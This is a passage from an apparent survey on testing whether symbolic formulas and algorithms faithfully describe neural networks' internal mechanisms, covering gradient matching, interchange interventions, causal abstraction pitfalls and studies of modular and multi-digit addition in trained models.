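This demonstration does not fully support Wetzel's conclusion, because his search fitted the formula to the labels in the data, not to the network's output. It shows that a formula that fits the data may not describe the network, which is the familiar difference between accuracy and fidelity. A search fitted to the network's raw scores might well have found the sum. But if the search had used only the network's yes-or-no answers on the same data, x₁x₂ would probably have matched those too, and the objection would hold.

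Wetzel's alternative is to compare gradients. He counts a unit f as encoding a quantity g if there is an invertible function φ with

f(x) = φ(g(x))

so that each can be recovered from the other. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is then φ′(g(x)) times the gradient of g. The two gradients lie along the same line at every input, whatever φ is. Wetzel scales each gradient to length 1 and has PySR's search engine look for the formula whose scaled gradients are closest to the network's.

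For example, let g = x₁² + 2x₂² and f = g³. At the point (1, 1), their gradients are (2, 4) and (54, 108), and both become (0.447, 0.894) after scaling to unit length. The rival formula x₁² + x₂² gives (0.707, 0.707), which is a squared distance of 0.10 from the other two. A formula that decreases whenever the unit increases has exactly the opposite scaled gradient, so it would get the worst possible score even though it contains the same information.

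The relabelling φ gives a formula much more freedom than the scale and offset in SRNet. With a single input variable, this is too much freedom, because every increasing function has the same scaled gradient. The line 0.5 + 0.25x would therefore match the sigmoid unit perfectly on any range. Wetzel acknowledges that the method cannot be used for functions of one variable, and recommends finding g first and then fitting φ with ordinary symbolic regression.

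He tried the method on six classification problems with a known formula and reports the exact form in four cases and a good approximation in two. A search fitted directly to the labels recovered three of the six. In one of his two approximate cases, the true rule was

x₁x₂ / [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] > 1

and the method returned x₁x₂ − [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²]. Wetzel describes this as a failure to learn the division. But a ratio of positive numbers exceeds 1 exactly when their difference exceeds 0, so the two expressions sort every case into the same classes. The network saw only the classes, and it may have learned the difference.

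Gradients can distinguish a surrogate from the unit it imitates even when their outputs match on realistic inputs. When h₁ and h₂ are both 0.5, the unit s(4h₁ − 4h₂) has the gradient (1, −1) and the surrogate s(8h₁ − 4) has (2, 0), which shows that the surrogate ignores h₂. The gradients differ because they depend on how each function behaves slightly off the line to which the network confines h₁ and h₂.

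But a gradient depends only on the function. Formulas that agree throughout a region have the same gradients there, so gradients with respect to a and b cannot distinguish the two ways of finding the larger number. Wetzel classifies his method as functional, not mechanistic, and says it does not matter for his purposes how the network calculates its output.

### Trained networks that take different routes

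The examples so far are mostly artificial, but ordinary training also seems to produce different mechanisms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, the task in Yip and colleagues' proof. The transformers reached perfect accuracy, apparently with two different algorithms.

Both algorithms place the whole numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, just as 10 o'clock plus three hours is 1 o'clock. This requires multiplying values derived from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do that using absolute values, which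 ReLUs can easily compute.

For each possible answer c, the two algorithms compute these scores from a circle with frequency w:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness of the Pizza algorithm. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. A Pizza network's accuracy was 91.4% with three circles left and 32.8% with only one.

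Both kinds of network are always right, so comparing their final answers would not distinguish them. Comparing raw scores would, because only the Pizza scores depend strongly on a − b. The gradients also differ. The average similarity between the gradients for the first and second input was 99% in one typical Pizza network and 33% in a typical Clock network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a formula based on the wrong algorithm can have a fairly high R².

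The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these two algorithms are versions of a single strategy. In this strategy, units that share a frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network combines several frequencies to pick out the right one. The paper compares the two versions to the same search program written with a linked list and with a queue.

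Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They examined groups of first-layer units with the same frequency in a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the values entering these units, and the points formed the same kind of disc. A design that keeps the two inputs separate at first needed four components, and its points formed a torus, the surface of a ring.

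Even on this account, trained networks can represent the same sum in different ways, though these are not the networks that Zhong and colleagues had in mind. The dispute also shows that "the same mechanism" has meaning only at a specified level of description, because two networks can share a strategy and still differ in every intermediate value.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study how much a network's hidden activations can vary without changing its output. They focus mostly on linear networks with one hidden layer, where the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ multiplies the hidden activations by Q but leaves the output unchanged. In one example, they chose weights so that the hidden activations formed an elephant when plotted, while the network still solved its task.

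A similar experiment rearranged a ReLU network's hidden activations for 1,024 images of handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants. The network still gave the same answer on every training image, although its exact scores were not preserved. Other changes, such as splitting one unit into two identical ones, preserve every output exactly and still alter the pattern of hidden activations.

In practice, networks may not have all of this freedom. Braun and colleagues prove that in the linear networks least affected by random noise in their weights, the training data determine the hidden activations, apart from rotations and reflections. Requiring good performance on new data or resistance to noisy inputs does not limit the activations in this way. Training that favours small weights may therefore push networks towards similar activations.

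A regression can predict one network's hidden activations well from another's even when the two networks compute different functions. A high R² after fitting free constants is therefore weak evidence that two hidden layers compute the same thing.

### Many explanations for one network

Even for a single trained network, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to list nearly every candidate explanation.

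There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and another is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). When a and b are both true, both bracketed expressions are true in the first formula and false in the second.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR with everything else removed. For each part, they then listed the ways of reading its units as logical operations that were consistent with the activations. There were 536 per part on average, or about 45,500 in total.

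The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate recipes and looking for units that played the role of their intermediate values. This test was stricter because the units had to respond like the recipe's own values when the researchers changed them by hand. Both recipes passed, in a total of 159 different placements. So interventions, the usual remedy for the weakness of output comparisons, do not guarantee a unique answer either.

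The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five units. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced this number, but only up to about four operations.

These counts do not carry over directly to formulas. The readings treat each activation as true or false, so very different activations can fit the same reading. A formula has to predict the actual values, which rules out far more candidates. Even so, matching values cannot distinguish between formulas that are equal everywhere, such as the two versions of the sigmoid.

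### When a matching function is enough

Méloux and colleagues also present the case for not worrying about this. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to serve its purpose, such as predicting what the network will do or helping someone control it. Physicists have long accepted a similar situation in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

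A surrogate used for compression does not need to share the network's mechanism. The formulas that Soybelman and colleagues put into their particle tracker have to run fast and keep the right hits, but they do not need to resemble the blocks they replaced. The mechanism also does not matter for prediction, as long as the inputs in use are like those in the test. If they are not, the mechanism matters indirectly, because a formula and a network that rely on different features are likely to fail on different inputs.

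Someone looking for a law of nature can ignore even fidelity to the network. Cranmer and colleagues, for example, extracted candidate force laws from graph networks. A force law describes the objects that exert the force, so new measurements of those objects can test it even if the network computes its outputs in an entirely different way.

A surrogate must match the network's mechanism when the question is about the network itself. Suppose a bank's network decides on loans, and its inputs include an applicant's postcode and ethnicity, which are closely related in the bank's data. A formula that uses only the postcode might match nearly every decision. It would be adequate for predicting who gets a loan, but an auditor could not use it to find out whether the network uses ethnicity.

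## Testing the mechanism directly

A formula with several steps implies both a relation between inputs and outputs and what should happen if someone changes the result of one step while the network is running. Researchers can test the second implication by intervening, that is, setting an internal value of the network by hand and observing the output.

### Copying a value between two runs

Take the formula f = (a + b)c, which has one intermediate value, u = a + b. The test has four steps:

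1. Propose a place in the network that holds u, such as a particular hidden unit.
2. Run the network on two inputs and record the value at that place each time.
3. Run the first input again, but set that place to its value from the second run.
4. Compare the output with the formula's result for u from the second input and c from the first.

Suppose the first input is a = 2, b = 3, c = 4, which gives 20, and the second is a = 1, b = 7, c = 10, which gives 80. With u = 8 from the second input and c = 4 from the first, the formula predicts 32. This pair works well because the network would still return 20 if the change had no effect, and would return 80 if it output the second run's answer.

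Two different networks can match f on every ordinary input. One adds a and b in a hidden unit and then multiplies the sum by c. The other computes ac and bc in hidden units and then adds them.

| Network | Value copied from the second run | Output | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)c | a + b = 8 | 32 | 32 |
| ac + bc | ac = 10 | 22 | 32 |
| ac + bc | bc = 70 | 78 | 32 |
| ac + bc | both | 80 | 32 |

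The network that computes ac + bc fails wherever one copies, because neither unit holds a + b separately from c.

Input pairs with equal values of a + b are also useful. If the second input is a = 4, b = 1, c = 10, then u is 5 in both runs, so copying it should change nothing and the (a + b)c network still returns 20. Copying ac = 40 into the other network gives 52.

A pass is informative only if the copied place holds the sum and no longer holds a and b separately, so different pairs with the same sum should leave the same value there. Copying the inputs a and b themselves would give 32 in either network, because that amounts to an ordinary run on 1, 7 and 4. For an approximate surrogate, the comparison also needs a tolerance and many random pairs.

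### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the theory behind this test in a series of papers from 2021, using definitions by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. The theory is known as causal abstraction, and copying a value between runs is an interchange intervention. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give a careful statement of it. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's intermediate values under which interventions on the two have matching effects. In practice, researchers only try values that some real input produces, and they report

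interchange intervention accuracy = (interventions after which network and algorithm give the same answer) / (all interventions tried)

An intermediate value can be spread across several units. Suppose a network has hidden units h₁ = u + c and h₂ = u − c and outputs (h₁² − h₂²)/4, which equals uc. For the two inputs above, the units hold (9, 1) and (18, −2). Copying only h₁ from the second input into the first gives 80.75, and copying only h₂ gives 19.25, so the network seems to fail the test. But u is the average of the two units. Changing that average from 5 to 8 while keeping the difference between the units fixed gives (12, 4), and the output is 32, which equals 8 × 4.

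Distributed alignment search, another method by Geiger and colleagues, looks for such combinations automatically. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, the method replaces the search over individual units with a gradient-based search over directions in the layer. It rotates the layer's axes, exchanges values along one or more of the new axes, and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure the accuracy on interventions not used in the search.

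### Equivalence and replaceability

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that one should also compare the intermediate values themselves. They split the network and the proposed program into the same number of steps. A decoder turns the network's activations after each step into the program's symbols, and an encoder turns symbols back into activations. Their four axioms combine two questions:

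| | Program's step receives the network's own decoded values | Program runs from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the intermediate value | component equivalence | prefix equivalence |
| Encode the result, put it back and compare the final answer | component replaceability | prefix replaceability |

The columns correspond to the isolated and chained comparisons, and the bottom row is a substitution test for one or more steps. Each axiom allows an error rate ε. Component equivalence, for example, requires that

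Prob[decoded value after step i = program's step i applied to the decoded value before it] ≥ 1 − ε

Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting mismatches on test inputs and report the upper 95% confidence limit. The chained versions need their own tests because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to half of them.

The main example is a small transformer that solves logic puzzles called 2-SAT. A puzzle is an expression such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), and the network has to determine whether any choice of true and false values makes the expression true. The puzzles had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible choices of values. The network was right on 99.76% of test puzzles.

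Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the network's first block converts the text into a list of clauses. In the second block, 34 hidden units test the puzzle against various choices of values, and the output is "satisfiable" if any of these units is active. They described the units in two ways. The simple description lists choices of values for each unit, any of which activates it. The detailed description uses decision trees, because some choices make a unit less active. The table gives ε for each step on its own.

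| Step | Equivalence | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| 34 units, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| 34 units, simple lists | 0.309 | 0.003 |
| Final "or" | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The value 0.00004 corresponds to a perfect match on the 80,000 test puzzles, but putting the decoded clauses back into the network changed up to 4.2% of its answers. The encoder inserts average activations, so it loses any other information the first block passed on.

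The results for the 34 units are more surprising. The simple lists describe the units less accurately than the decision trees but do less damage when they replace them. Anyone who looked only at final answers would choose the worse description of the units. (An equivalence error here means that at least one of the 34 units was wrong, so a typical unit does much better than 0.182 or 0.309 suggests.)

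Good replaceability also depended on the encoder. A unit counted as active if its activation was above 0.5, but the encoder set active units to 2. Without this exaggeration, ε rose from 0.013 to 0.249 for the decision trees and from 0.003 to 0.135 for the simple lists.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published account of a network that adds modulo 113. The account expresses the Clock algorithm as formulas, and its second step computes cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for five frequencies w. The final answers matched perfectly, but the intermediate values did so only under a definition of equality that ignores differences with no effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed on every input (ε = 1). The formulas therefore give the right answers without reproducing the network's intermediate numbers, and readers of a report that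 omitted the definition of equality would not know this.

### Formulas for addition in a language model

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested formulas inside much larger models, mainly GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They gave it all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% right. They proposed that the model represents a number a by a fixed linear combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

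cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period, these values trace a helix as a increases, so they call the whole representation a helix.

To test it, they ran the model on one sum, such as 23 + 45, and then on another sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activations for the first number with the helix formula's values for 23. They measured how much this raised the model's score for 68, the answer to the original sum. For comparison, they inserted the real activations, the first nine principal components of the activations, and a polynomial fit with nine terms. The table shows the largest rise at any layer.

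| Task | Real activations | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| 1.5 × a | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activations, compared with 74% for the principal components. Nine principal components have the lowest possible squared error of any nine-dimensional fit to the same data. They therefore fit the activations more closely than the helix but have less effect on the answer, presumably because some of their dimensions capture variation that the model does not use for adding. On the last three tasks, the principal components have the larger effect, and Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the model's representations of numbers have some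 structure that the helix misses.

They report another case in which a close fit performed poorly. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997. When they added numbers by their positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is larger than the gap of 1 between neighbouring numbers.

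Several controls support the helix. It still worked for numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations altogether.

They also fitted a formula to the weighted sum entering each of 4,587 hidden units, about 1% of the total:

Σ cₜ·t + Σ cₜ,ᴛ·cos(2π(t − dₜ,ᴛ)/T)

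where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the four periods. This gives each unit 27 fitted constants. With the formulas' values in these units and all other units fixed at their averages, the model did about 75% as well as with the real values in the same units.

These interventions are good evidence about which quantities the model uses, but they leave one step unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the helices for a and b using an identity such as

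cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

but they could not isolate this calculation. The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which may use other methods as well.

Researchers can also compare a proposed mechanism with the model's mistakes. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Such errors are unsurprising if the model's representation of numbers repeats every ten. Errors of −10 were not significantly more common when the sum required a carry, which counts against the alternative explanation that the model failed to carry.

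### Perturbing a replacement model

Circuit tracing applies the same idea to transcoders. It uses a transcoder's features to draw a diagram of how the model reached an answer. It then suppresses or strengthens a feature in the original model to see whether the output changes as the diagram implies. The MIT licence experiment was this kind of test, and the changed prediction supports the claim that the model uses the verb-list features.

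A perturbation can also expose a step that the surrogate skips. In the hand-built network for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), setting the four first-layer units to 0 on an input that makes the expression true would make the second-layer unit output ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. The cross-layer transcoder's lookup table would still give 1, because it maps the inputs directly to that unit's output.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

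A test can become too easy to pass if researchers may choose any map between the network and the algorithm. The ac + bc network shows how. Suppose its hidden layer also carries c, so that for the first input it holds (8, 12, 4). A map could turn these values into

(ac + bc)/c = 5, ac/c = 2 and c = 4

Replacing the 5 with the 8 from the second run and reversing the map gives ac = 8, bc = 24 and c = 4. The output is now 32, as the formula predicts. The map is reversible as long as c is not 0, so by this test the network adds a and b, then multiplies the sum by c. But the map did the division, and the network itself never computes a + b.

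Sutter and colleagues prove that almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of a network under some map if the network solves the task, every layer keeps all the information about the input, every layer can produce every possible output, and some other mild conditions hold. Small layers can lose information about the input. For example, if a layer holds ac and bc but not c, the inputs (a, b, c) = (2, 3, 4) and (1, 1.5, 8) both give ac = 8 and bc = 12, so no map could recover a + b.

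They then trained neural networks as flexible maps to see whether such matches arise in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate value, the order in which the names appear. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

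Simpler maps are one remedy. Maps that just rotate the axes did well on the sentence task only after the model had learned it. A test using them would also correctly reject the ac + bc network. That network's output is a sum of hidden values, so exchanging values between two runs along any fixed directions produces a number from one run plus a number from the other. The formula requires a product of the two, 8 × 4, which does not split into such a sum. But some networks may store information in ways that these maps cannot find, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

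*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates the theorem to older arguments in philosophy that almost any physical system implements almost any computation. People had hoped to block those arguments by requiring the right causal relations as well as the right states. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if the translation between system and computation is "completely unconstrained".

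Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the flexible maps did badly on the new names. This suggests that the maps relied on the particular names rather than finding a general variable in the model. Running the same search on a network with random weights would also have revealed the problem, as with other scores.

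### A control that the network does not use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how even a linear map can mislead by connecting two unrelated directions in a layer. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other affects the output.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The number g is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and later layers ignore it. The number n controls the verb, which is "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. All the sentences have singular subjects, so n is always −1. Now use the linear map

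(g, n) → (g, 2g − n)

For "the man", this gives (−1, −1). Copying the first value from "the woman" changes it to (1, −1), and reversing the map gives g = 1 and n = 3, so the verb becomes "are". The intervention seems to show that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the network never uses g.

An ordinary run would expose this example, because the network gives "is" for "the woman". *Parasite Features* also includes a more worrying case, in which the ordinary answers are right. Llama3.1-8B gets about 99% of two-digit additions right, and a natural hypothesis is that it stores whether the units digits produce a carry. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which does have a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

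Rotating the axes did not yield a carry value that worked in this way. A slightly more flexible linear map did, and interventions using it succeeded in most cases at the best layer. But removing the two directions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. So changing these directions can change the tens digit, but the model's addition barely depends on them. This is strong evidence against the proposed carry value but not proof, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The helix in GPT-J passed the corresponding test, since removing it did about as much harm as removing all the activations for that number.

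Sutter and colleagues also looked at where ordinary inputs lie in the plane that the map uses. When they tested a genuine feature, subject-verb number agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. When they tested the carry value, inputs with and without a carry both lay in a region where the answer did not change, and the intervention had to push them out of it.

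### Values that the network never produces

Some interventions create states that no input can produce. In the earlier example with h₁ = s(x) and h₂ = s(−x), h₁ and h₂ always add up to 1. The pair (h₁, h₂) is (0.881, 0.119) at x = 2 and (0.119, 0.881) at x = −2. Copying only h₁ from the run at x = 2 to the run at x = −2 gives (0.881, 0.881). The unit s(4h₁ − 4h₂) then returns 0.5, while its surrogate s(8h₁ − 4) returns 0.955. This difference shows that the surrogate does not depend on h₂, but not that it will ever be wrong in ordinary use.

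Researchers disagree about how much this weakens intervention tests. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that an intervention can combine a direction that later layers ignore with a "dormant" one, which never varies on real inputs but would change the output if it did. The intervention then works through a route that is inactive in normal runs. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses them is not necessarily wrong. *Parasite Features* adds that the direction that changes the output may be active for other inputs. In the gender example, plural subjects would normally make n positive. Checking that an intervened state looks realistic would therefore not catch every false match. Reports of intervention tests should still compare the intervened states with ordinary ones, because a test that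 succeeds only far outside the normal range is weak evidence about normal runs.

### Networks with a known mechanism

The best way to check a test is to run it on networks whose mechanism is already known. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) produces such networks by compiling a program into a transformer's weights. A good test should accept the compiled program and reject other programs with the same outputs. Adding an unused unit, like the one for gender, makes the check harder, because the test should also reject any explanation that relies on that unit.

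Researchers can also train a network under constraints that make its mechanism easy to read. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with an architecture called the Discrete Transformer. An ordinary transformer adds the output of each block to a shared list of numbers, where different quantities can overlap. The Discrete Transformer gives each new quantity its own place and never overwrites it. Attention can only copy values between positions, and small modules do the arithmetic. Each module usually reads two numbers. During training, its choice of inputs starts soft and gradually hardens until it picks exactly one place for each input.

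After training, the program checks whether each attention component follows a simple rule, such as copying the value one position back or picking the largest value in a window. PySR fits a formula to each arithmetic module. Each module has only two inputs, which makes the search much easier, and Zhang and colleagues say it reliably finds exact expressions such as 2u₁ + u₂. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each quantity with its formula or copying rule until only the original inputs remain, which produces a short Python program. They report that this method works about as well as an earlier one for recurrent networks on tasks both can handle, and that it also works on tasks with continuous intermediate values.

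Such a network removes the hardest part of the intervention test, because the location of each intermediate value and the inputs to each module are known. More than one formula may still fit a module. If a module computes the parity of two bits, its inputs are always 0 or 1, and x + y − 2xy and (x − y)² give the same result in all four cases. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the constraints could lead to different programs with equivalent results.

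The graph networks that Tan and colleagues used to recover force laws are less constrained, but their design also separates the parts of the calculation. In these networks, the change in a particle's motion has the form

A(Σⱼ B(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where B computes something for each pair of particles and A turns the total into a prediction. Tan and colleagues trained networks on four simulated systems, with forces between charges, spring forces, and repulsive forces proportional to 1/r and 1/r². They pruned unneeded parts of the output of B during training, so they did not have to tell the network how many dimensions the system had. The formulas they fitted to B had the correct form in all four cases.

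A direct search on the raw data failed. Tan and colleagues explain that with N candidate formulas for each of A and B, searching for both at once requires checking N² combinations, while fitting them separately requires checking only 2N formulas. If N is 1,000, that is a million combinations compared with 2,000 formulas.

The sum in the middle also limits what B can learn. If B returned twice the force, A could halve the total. If B returned the cube of the force, the total would no longer determine the combined force. For example, forces of 1 and 3 have the same sum as forces of 2 and 2, but their cubes add up to 28 and 16. When B outputs only as many numbers as the force has components, training therefore strongly favors computing the force itself, apart from a change of scale or axes. This is a reason to expect the mechanism to match as well as the output.

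Success on these networks shows that symbolic regression can recover a mechanism whose parts are small, separate and already located. The parts of an ordinary network may not be like this. An MLP block in Qwen2.5-1.5B reads 1,536 numbers at once, and nothing in training requires the model to represent any intermediate quantity separately. The work on GPT-J shows that some quantities in an ordinary model can still be found and tested, but the researchers had to guess the form of the representation first.
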